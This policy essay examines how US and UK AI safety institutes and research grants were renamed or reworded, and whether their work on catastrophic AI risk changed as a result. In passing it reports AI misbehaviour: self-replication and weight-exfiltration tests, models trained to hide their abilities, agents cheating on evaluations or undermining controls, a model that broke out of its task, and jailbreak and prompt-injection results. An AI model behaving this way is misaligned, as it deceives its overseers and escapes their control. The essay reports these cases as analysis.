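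NIH requested some of these changes. In March 2025 it told its staff that if an award contained DEI language but did not support DEI activities, they should ask for a new version with "the DEI language removed". The records don't show who made each edit, so the 39.7 percent figure combines compliance with self-censorship. An earlier study that Xie and colleagues cite found that similar terms became less common in NIH abstracts from late 2024, before this instruction, which suggests that some applicants changed their wording in anticipation.

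Xie and colleagues also examined whether the research had changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects whose summaries had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group. In 20, only the wording differed, and in 49 the new summary also changed a stated aim, outcome or other part of the study concerning that group. This does not prove that the scientists' work changed, because a team can rewrite its aims and carry on as before. Clinical trial records provide a partial check. Among trials that had named the group in their entry criteria, 7 of 45 stopped doing so when the grant summary dropped the name, compared with 5 of 105 when the summary stayed the same, though this difference could be due to chance.

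The edits also distorted the government's statistics. NIH calculates its spending on each subject with software that analyzes grant text. Among continuing projects that NIH had counted as minority health research, 99.4 percent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with only 15.7 percent of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. The projects kept their funding, so part of the apparent fall in spending came from changes in wording. Kempner warned in 2008 that "cleansed" abstracts made it hard to tell whether funding for sex research had dropped. An analyst who counted AI safety grants by searching for "alignment" could also mistake a change in wording for a change in funding.

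Rewording does not always protect a project. Of the NIH awards that named sexual and gender minorities, 46.7 percent were terminated at some point, against 4.8 percent of all awards. A large gap remained after Xie and colleagues adjusted for the number of listed words, so they concluded that the administration objected to the population and not only to the vocabulary.

Self-censorship can spread beyond grant applications. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, examined 28,081 economics working papers, which economists post before peer review and whose content the government doesn't control. After early 2025, economists at American universities that rely more on federal money became less likely to use flagged words when writing about gender, race or the environment. The drop was 2.5 percentage points relative to economists at less dependent universities. It also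 appeared in papers that didn't acknowledge federal funding, which points to self-censorship rather than cancelled grants. About half of the drop came from papers whose main question concerned one of those subjects, so some economists seem to have changed topic as well as vocabulary. The result is somewhat uncertain, because the effect was about half as large and no longer statistically significant when Rohner and colleagues classified each author only by their own university.

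None of these studies covers research on catastrophic AI risk. They concern subjects that politicians had openly attacked, whereas both parties have supported some work on AI security. If AI researchers behave like Kempner's respondents, some would remove words such as "extinction" and fewer would drop projects, but this is an inference from other fields. Researchers might also add fashionable words to attract money, such as "security" where they once wrote "alignment". Searching for forbidden words would not reveal that change.

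### Would less exposure help?

If open records make researchers cautious, an agency with fewer open records might speak more freely. Some people cite the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious, high-risk research, as an example. Parliament left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act when it created the agency in 2022, after ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small organisation. ARIA has openly described catastrophic risk from AI as a reason to fund research.

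ARIA's example alone cannot show that the exemption caused its openness, because ARIA differs from NSF in many other ways. Its purpose is to take risks, its programme directors have unusual freedom, and it began work on AI while the British government was warning of severe dangers. A director who already cared about catastrophic risk might have used the same words under any records law. UK AISI, which is part of a department that the Act covers, has also discussed loss of control publicly. The exemption protects at most the emails and rejected proposals behind ARIA's public statements, since any critic can read what ARIA says on its website. A better test would follow several agencies before and after a change in their disclosure rules and compare them with similar agencies whose rules stayed the same.

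Recent moves towards secrecy in the United States have concerned tests of AI models more than grants. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the report and added that CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally. The instruction came amid worries that advanced models could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons.

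Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure products. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", but accepted that intelligence agencies should also take part in testing.

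H.R. 9363, the bill to establish CAISI in law, would add a legal barrier to disclosure. The House Science Committee's substitute text would use Exemption 3 to exempt from FOIA anything a company shared with the centre's director for its work. The centre could not publish the information without the company's consent, and no government could use it to regulate the activity concerned. A separate clause allows the director to publish evaluations but does not require it.

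These two clauses could conflict. Suppose a company gives CAISI early access to a model, and testers find that the model hides its mistakes from the people supervising it. The director could publish the evaluation, but the company might block any part that relied on information it had supplied. CAISI would not need consent to report on a Chinese model it had downloaded from the internet. The public could therefore learn more about the faults of openly released Chinese models than about those of unreleased American ones.

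Secrecy protects some things worth protecting. A report that explained how testers got a model to help design a pathogen would also help a terrorist. If test questions leak, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which would make later scores nearly meaningless. Companies take part in the tests voluntarily and could stop if they expected a government report to reveal their trade secrets. Fewer searchable grant records would also make it harder to compile lists like Cruz's.

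Leaving an evaluation unpublished also keeps it from people who might catch a bad test or a misleading claim. In 2023 the House Science Committee criticised AI safety research for its secrecy, and the same criticism applies to an unpublished evaluation. Members of Congress could still ask CAISI for its results, because FOIA's exemptions do not allow an agency to withhold information from Congress. But they rarely have the expertise to check a technical evaluation, and outside scientists who do would not be able to see it.

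Much of this conflict would disappear if CAISI published some facts about every evaluation and withheld dangerous details, such as harmful prompts. It could state which risks it had tested for, describe its methods in general terms and say how confident it was in the result. If CAISI published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it had tested a model for loss of control and found no problem, or had never run the test.

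## What changed when "safety" institutes were renamed

The British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes in public, and ministers, reporters and the institutes' staff left a long record from before and after. That record makes it easier to check whether the work changed along with the name. When researchers privately reword an abstract to avoid a keyword search, outsiders can rarely tell whether the research changed too.

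The British and American AI safety institutes both date from November 2023. The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. That June, the American government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

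### What Britain removed from the remit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in 2023 that the British institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". By early 2025 its work covered crime and security, AI's wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and the effectiveness of safety measures, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

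Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. The institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the public can download them.

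Two of Kyle's four examples could be catastrophic. A pathogen could kill millions of people, and a cyber-attack could cut off a country's electricity. The other two, fraud and child sexual abuse, do terrible harm to their victims but could hardly disable a whole society, so staff who move to the criminal misuse team may have less time for catastrophic risk.

Kyle told Onwurah that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", though he cited no survey. A minister who answers to Parliament would understandably like the new list, because few voters would object to public money for catching people who make abuse images with AI, while research on AI that escapes human control takes longer to explain.

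Kyle also claimed that little had changed. In *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement made to Parliament on the same day as the letter, he said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also insisted that it had focused on security from the start. But Kyle wrote in the letter that the institute "will not focus" on bias, which sounds like a new decision. In the statement, he said its work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias, which sounds like a description of existing practice.

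The record fits the letter better. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport or emergency services. Bias may never have been among the institute's largest concerns, but it was part of the remit until Kyle removed it.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, was "deeply concerned" by the exclusion. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Kyle wrote in the letter that his department dealt with such harms through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, which helps organisations adopt AI responsibly. Neither appears to fully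 replace an institute whose staff can test advanced models before release.

### Loss of control at the British institute

Meyer also thought that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". That was a fair reading of the announcement, which focused on criminals and hostile states. The announcement came the same week as a summit in Paris where the US Vice President, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the summit's final declaration. Meyer suggested that Britain was aligning itself with the Trump administration. The timing supports him, but Kyle never gave that as a reason.

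Kyle's letter and statement, which came after Meyer's article, weaken the claim about loss of control. Both cite the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" if people were not directing them. Kyle told Parliament that the institute would be "critical" to dealing with such risks. He did not use the phrase "loss of control", and the passage comes near the end of each document, well after the discussion of weapons and fraud.

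The institute's published research is stronger evidence. In April 2025 its staff released RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents have the skills needed to copy themselves to other computers and keep running there. The agents they tested could rent computing power and copy a model's files out of a weakly protected system, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

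Two months is a short time in research, so most of that work must have been under way before Kyle changed the name. A study from December 2025 is better evidence. One group of researchers trained some models to hide their abilities during tests, and a second group could not reliably identify which ones. Methods that examined the models' internal activity, roughly what the hypothetical interpretability team proposes, seemed promising but raised false alarms. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers.

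Kyle was largely right that work on loss of control would continue, but wrong that work on social harms would. His researchers kept testing whether models might evade oversight after "security" replaced "safety" in the institute's name. The new name may even have protected this work, because a model that copies itself out of a laboratory is easy to describe as a security breach.

### "Demonstrable risks" in Washington

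In August 2024, NIST described the American institute's purpose as to advance "the science of AI safety" and address the dangers of the most advanced systems (NIST, 2024). The Trump administration dropped that language in stages.

The first change was to the research agreement that members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium sign with NIST. The consortium had more than 280 members, including companies and universities. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members in a new version of the agreement (the article is reproduced in EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*). NIST had also dropped the development of tools for tracing where content comes from and labelling synthetic content. Instead, it asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable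 human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

Both governments had now changed their policy on bias. Kyle said the institute would leave bias to other programmes. NIST kept the word but seems to have changed its meaning from unequal treatment of groups of people to political slant.

The list of skills does not forbid anything, so a university team that studied deceptive models could have signed the new agreement and continued its work. The agreement's practical effect is hard to judge. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders cannot compare its earlier work with what came later.

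When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change to CAISI in June 2025, he said national security had long served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The complaint was odd because the institute could not regulate anyone and relied on voluntary agreements with companies. A week later, in *NIST Announcements* (Burkhardt, 2025), NIST's acting director called the new centre "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI.

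The centre's tasks have barely changed since then, judging by its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in late November 2026. The centre tests AI for national security risks, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American systems with those of adversaries, and checks the adversaries' systems for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence.

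The word "demonstrable", like the House Science Committee's earlier demand for well-tested methods, favours risks that testers can already measure. Officials did not include loss of control among their examples, though they never said the centre should ignore it. A cautious director could therefore choose not to work on it without breaking any rule.

The centre must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Kyle's letter includes no comparable task. The task gives the centre's staff a conflict of interest. If they published evidence of a dangerous fault in an American model, a foreign regulator could use it to justify the kind of rule the staff are supposed to oppose.

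### The international network

The two institutes also belong to a group that changed its name. In November 2024, ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They intended it to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (*Mission Statement*, 2024). In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

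The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. That explains why "measurement" was added but not why "safety" was dropped. The British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their own names, and American officials would probably have found it awkward to keep attending meetings of "safety institutes". This is a guess, since no member has said so publicly.

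The network kept all ten members. Its published work since then has been about methods for evaluating AI, including a list of key practices and open questions. Better testing methods can help with research on any risk, including loss of control, so in this case the new name is weak evidence of whether the members still worry about catastrophe.

### Money and staff

CAISI's budget stayed at $10 million a year after the renaming. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press later reported that the British budget was about eight times as large, so the two ratios imply roughly $60 million to $80 million a year. The British government had given £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute in 2023. A one-off sum is hard to compare with an annual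 budget, but ministers do not seem to have cut spending when they dropped "safety" from the name.

The American institute's staff had a more anxious time. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on layoffs that threatened to gut it, and noted that Lutnick had told senators three weeks earlier that NIST had "some of the greatest scientists in the world". CAISI has since lost people, including two directors in 2026. But Transformer reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and expert on loss of control whose appointment caused a row in 2024, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026. The Trump administration had kept that post despite removing "safety" from the centre's name.

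The British institute's links to the security services became closer. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer argued that these connections give the institute more influence in government than CAISI has, though neither body can force a company to do anything.

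### What CAISI found out about Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its best-known work, a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. The White House had told CAISI in the AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models. The main findings, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, concern quite different questions.

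| Finding | Mainly relevant to |
|---|---|
| The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best | Competition, and to some extent cyber-attacks |
| One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance | Competition |
| Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions from a third party | Security of users |
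| With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models | Misuse |
| DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Propaganda |
| Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 | Competition |

The jailbreak result seems the most relevant to catastrophe, because a model that answers malicious requests could help someone plan an attack, but the danger from a determined group depends more on what the model can do. DeepSeek lets people download its models, and anyone who runs one on their own computer can get round its safeguards however strong they are, as NIST (2026) acknowledged when it released a later evaluation. None of the main findings concerned help with biological or chemical weapons, although CAISI's remit names both, and none concerned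 models that evade their operators.

Lutnick presented the results as a victory, saying "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI counted misleading political claims even though the administration had been ending grants for research on misinformation. Officials apparently objected to such research when it might affect Americans' speech but welcomed it when it examined a Chinese chatbot's output.

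Later evaluations were more useful for judging misuse. In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released for anyone to download on 16 June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The result can be read as a score in a race between two countries, but it also gives a rough idea of how long a hospital or power company has to repair its software before anyone can download a model with similar hacking ability and remove its safeguards. The gap here was about four months, though one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

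NIST released this assessment about a month after administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on models. The halt was therefore incomplete, and the published report was about a Chinese model.

CAISI's remaining public work mainly supports AI adoption, though some of it could also reduce the risk of disaster. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate the AI tools those agencies use (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). Much of its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims to make agents secure and able to work with one another, also concerns procurement and adoption, although an agent that strangers can't hijack is less likely to cause a disaster. Also in March, NIST (2026) published a report on monitoring AI after release, based on three CAISI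 workshops and a literature review. The report could help people notice a dangerous failure early, but its stated aims include "supporting confident AI adoption".

A post on the centre's research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations comes closer to the topic of loss of control. If an agent can score well without doing the task, testers may badly misjudge what it can do and whether it follows instructions.

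### Tests before release, and the June 2026 order

CAISI's work on American models has much more to do with catastrophic risk, and the public sees very little of it. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* says the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

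Companies often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters for catastrophic misuse because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens might still contain detailed information about them, and testers can only find out by switching off the refusals. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, with experts from other agencies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the announcement a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

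White House officials soon told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Trump signed the order on 2 June. It set up a voluntary system in which companies give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

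The order gave the lead to other agencies. Its third section gave the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. They had to consult several officials, including NIST's director, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Some people in the administration thought the order handed CAISI's existing work to a new group, the *Journal* reported.

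The order also used a narrower idea of risk than CAISI's remit. It defines a "covered frontier model" by its cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could teach a novice to make a nerve agent would fall outside the definition, even though CAISI's remit covers chemical weapons. The NSA does have far more staff and secure computers than CAISI, and developers can't train their models on test questions they have never seen, but these advantages only help with the risks that the NSA decides to test.

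Two sources told Transformer that CAISI continued testing, but the results seem to have had little effect on policy. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models with export controls in 2026, CAISI had apparently tested the model in question days before, and its director had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities. Transformer concluded that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders, and that the centre's findings had little influence on it.

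Transformer also reported that in the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, both companies listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since CAISI could have reported problems privately or in classified form. But the public has better evidence of what the British testers achieved, including on American models.

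### "Super Intelligence" and the return of loss of control

On 29 May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name as well, making it the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said the new name reflected broader goals, including promoting the use of American AI. It created six task groups, most of which deal with evaluation methods, documentation and draft standards. One brings back an earlier group on chemical and biological security, which clearly concerns catastrophic misuse. Another has "Bias" in its title and "misinformation" in its description. Its purpose is to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, which may explain why those words were allowed.

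The next change of name, which was unrelated to the centre's work, came in late September, when Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms people at every task (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). An American official who writes about "SI security" may now mean the security of an ordinary chatbot. Anyone who counts federal research on superintelligence by searching for the term will find a large but meaningless increase after that date.

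The centre's ties to the White House grew closer. On 12 October a news site reported that three of its senior officials would work there under the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In November two former officials confirmed anonymously that the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. The centre still had no permanent head.

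Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that access to the President could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, worried that treating model safety as a national security matter would push aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. British critics had made a similar complaint about Kyle's decision nearly two years earlier.

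Yet that autumn the centre also produced its clearest public work on loss of control. In October, the centre, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for AI developers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they deal with AI agents that act without instructions and undermine the controls meant to keep them within a task or "preserve human oversight". Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behaviour, confirm that an agent is contained before letting it resume work, and notify the government. The consortium gained another task group on monitoring and containing agents, whose members commented on the draft.

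NIST began this work before the July attack on Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its permitted task, though the attack must have made it seem more urgent. In May, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that agents might fail faster than people could respond (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). NIST justified the guidance by citing a recommendation in the AI Action Plan about "incident response", a standard cybersecurity term for what an organisation does after a breach.

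The practices are voluntary, and guidance on handling a failure is less than research into why models evade control or how to prevent it. Still, the centre's staff had found a way to work on loss of control by describing it in cybersecurity terms, under a President who had dropped "safety" from the centre's name. In late November, their official remit still listed only cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks to focus on.

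## Whether relabelled grants still address catastrophic risk

NSF's web page *Super Intelligence*, online in October 2026, describes the agency as a major federal funder of "SI research", using President Trump's new term for AI. The name doesn't show whether any of the money funds work on catastrophic risk. Finding out requires checking for drift, which occurs when researchers move away from studying the risk their work set out to address.

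Three public programmes are useful to compare because officials justified them so differently. They presented NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems as a way to improve safety in fields such as healthcare, and AI Forge as a way to strengthen American national security. The UK AI Security Institute runs the third, the Alignment Project.

### Four questions about a grant

1. What failure does the project study?
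2. Would its result apply to more capable general systems?
3. Does its measure of success track safety or ordinary performance?
4. Who can use the result?

AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, so the relevant failures include helping a novice make a pathogen and pursuing a goal the operators did not choose. Mild versions of these failures are also relevant. For example, a chatbot that claims to have finished a task it never started is a nuisance, but researchers might learn from it how a more capable system would deceive people. A self-driving car that misreads a muddy road sign endangers people nearby, but the same fault seems unlikely to kill millions.

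General systems, such as large language models, can do many kinds of task. An engineer may be able to prove that a particular drone will never leave its flight path, but the proof depends on equations for how that drone moves. Nobody has equations like that for a model that writes software and answers emails.

The third question matters because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes of most kinds, so a team could report that its model had become safer when it had only become more capable overall. The fourth matters because a method reduces risk only if someone can obtain and use it. The company that runs a model can apply a technique that requires access to the model's internal activity, but a hospital that rents the model over the internet can't.

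The hypothetical interpretability team does fairly well on these questions. It would publish its method, and developers could try it on larger models. It also compares its intervention with a random alteration of the same model, so greater capability can't explain the difference in results. It is weakest on the first question, because none of the models it tests has a hidden goal.

A project that fails all four questions shouldn't count as spending on catastrophic risk, but it can still deserve funding. Work on muddy road signs, for example, may well save more lives in the next ten years than work on deceptive models.

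### Telling safety from better performance

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) addressed the third question with a statistical test of whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary benchmarks don't. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the Statement on AI Risk.

The researchers put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. That single combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between chat models, so they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. The scores in their published examples range from 4.85 for a large Mixtral model to −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.

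Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6D ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. An invented example with five models shows how it works.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
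|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 4 |

For test A, D is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, so anyone who knew the capability ranking could nearly predict the safety ranking. For test B, D is 14 and the correlation is 0.3, which is below the 0.4 threshold that Ren and colleagues use for a low correlation. The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

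Scores on two benchmarks that developers use to measure alignment rose with models' general capabilities. The correlation was 0.787 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 0.621 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlations were almost the same when Ren and colleagues replaced the capabilities score with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score by training a bigger model, and the researchers call it "safetywashing" to present that kind of gain as progress on safety.

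One objection is that a property can rise with capability and still matter. Newer cars tend to have both stronger engines and better brakes, but the brakes still do a different job. Some alignment researchers also expect capability and alignment to stop improving together later, when a model stays skilful in an unfamiliar situation but pursues the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues reply that if such dangerous cases persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. That is a good criticism of the benchmarks but a weaker one of alignment research, much of which has little to do with whether users like a chatbot's answers.

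A low correlation doesn't prove much either. A benchmark that marked answers by tossing a coin would be useless but have a correlation near zero, and Ren and colleagues accept that their test can't establish a benchmark's quality. They ran it on models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the exact figures may have changed.

They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability. Grant reviewers could ask applicants to do the same, or to compare two versions of one model, as the hypothetical team does.

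### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for this programme and filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. NSF planned to award $20 million over fiscal 2023 and 2024. In the solicitation, NSF justified the work by citing the use of AI in healthcare, criminal justice, finance and autonomous systems, and did not mention extinction or AI takeover.

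The aide might also have overlooked "competently achieving unintended objectives" on NSF's list of undesirable behaviours. For example, a scheduling program told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might do so by deleting patients who are slow to answer messages. People who worry about loss of control fear the same failure in a system too capable for anyone to correct. NSF also invited research on the internal logic of learned models, to find unexpected behaviour that outside tests would miss.

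NSF addressed the third question long before Ren and colleagues did. In February 2023 it ruled out proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising standard measures of performance, such as accuracy. It also wanted theories and methods that went beyond specific problems and applied to state-of-the-art systems, which is relevant to the second question.

Excluding research on adversaries ruled out most work on catastrophic misuse. A team that wanted to stop terrorists from tricking a chatbot into helping with a weapon would have had to apply elsewhere. NSF didn't say whether a model that deceives its overseers counts as an adversary, so a cautious applicant might have avoided that subject too.

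The first awards totalled $10.9 million for 11 projects. The rough grouping below is based on NSF's summaries of the projects, each one or two sentences long.

| Main subject | Lead universities | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots, power systems and other autonomous systems | Princeton; Virginia Tech with Berkeley; Illinois with South Carolina; Virginia; Nebraska-Lincoln with Augusta | 5 |
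| General methods for systems that learn | Wisconsin–Madison; Michigan with Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania; Pennsylvania with Berkeley | 4 |
| Generative AI | Harvard; UCLA with Illinois | 2 |

Harvard's project most clearly addresses loss of control. Its title includes "Near and Long Term", and the researchers want mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. The UCLA and Illinois team aims to align AI with human values, but also to prevent discrimination and build public trust, so it is unclear how much of its work addresses catastrophic risk.

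The four general projects are harder to classify. The Wisconsin team is designing ways to detect data unlike anything a system saw in training. Developers might use such a method to notice when a language model is handling unfamiliar input, but it would address confident mistakes rather than wrong goals. The Michigan team and one of the Pennsylvania teams study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Language models are also trained this way, so guarantees about it could be valuable if they hold for systems that large. The other Pennsylvania team, working with Berkeley, studies how much risk a system should take to learn about an unfamiliar environment.

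The Virginia Tech project is a doubtful case even within the first group. It studies power systems under rare conditions, and a long national blackout could disable institutions on a very large scale. The project therefore addresses a possible catastrophe, but it provides little information about general AI.

On a strict reading, one or two of the 11 projects bear directly on loss of control, and a more generous reading that includes all the general methods raises the count to six. None of the summaries mentions deception, weapons or extinction. The full proposals would give more detail, and the count excludes the second round, which had a January 2024 deadline.

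NSF's demand for rigour may be part of the explanation. Every applicant had to define safety precisely for their system and show how to establish it. An engineer can specify that a car must stay at least two metres from a pedestrian, but nobody has a comparable formula for "does not manipulate its users". Grants of more than $800,000 also required an experiment on a real system. NSF may also have received few proposals on deceptive models, but outsiders can't check this because it keeps declined proposals private.

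If Open Philanthropy hoped mainly for research on advanced AI, much of the first round funded other work. No politician had to object for this to happen, and the programme kept the word "safe" in its name. University teams normally publish their results, so any developer can read them, but nothing in the programme obliged developers to act on them.

### AI Forge

NSF's 2026 programme with DARPA has a much more military justification, but its planners described loss of control more plainly. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, sets out 15 research challenges, which grew partly out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The programme's three research areas come directly from the AI Action Plan.

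| Area | Examples of topics |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | What causes a model's behaviour; failures that emerge only after many steps; how to judge scientific work by AI that surpasses human experts |
| Control | Systems whose goals differ from what people intended; the origins of AI components; tests that predict how an agent will behave in use |
| Adversarial robustness | Corrupted training data; attacks by other AI systems; attacks on groups of agents |

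DARPA justifies the programme by pointing to AI's use in "warfighting functions", where decisions can be a matter of life and death and systems may act faster than people can supervise them. It argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. In its announcement, NSF also promised benefits for national security and "ultimately, all Americans".

In the section on control, DARPA uses terms any alignment researcher would know, including misalignment, deception and goal drift, and wants the research to help preserve "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". That answers the second question about as directly as a funder can. The whole area of adversarial robustness also falls within what NSF had excluded from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, so the change from "safe" to "national security" brought some work relevant to misuse back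 into scope.

DARPA's use of the term "goal misgeneralisation" is a reason for caution. In the definition that Ren and colleagues quote, a system's abilities carry over to a new situation but its goal does not. DARPA describes goal misgeneralisation as a learned capability that works in training and then fails catastrophically in a new situation. A drone that can't recognise a runway in snow would fit DARPA's description, though its goal hasn't changed. A programme manager could fund work on this problem as research on misaligned goals without misleading anyone who had read only DARPA's description.

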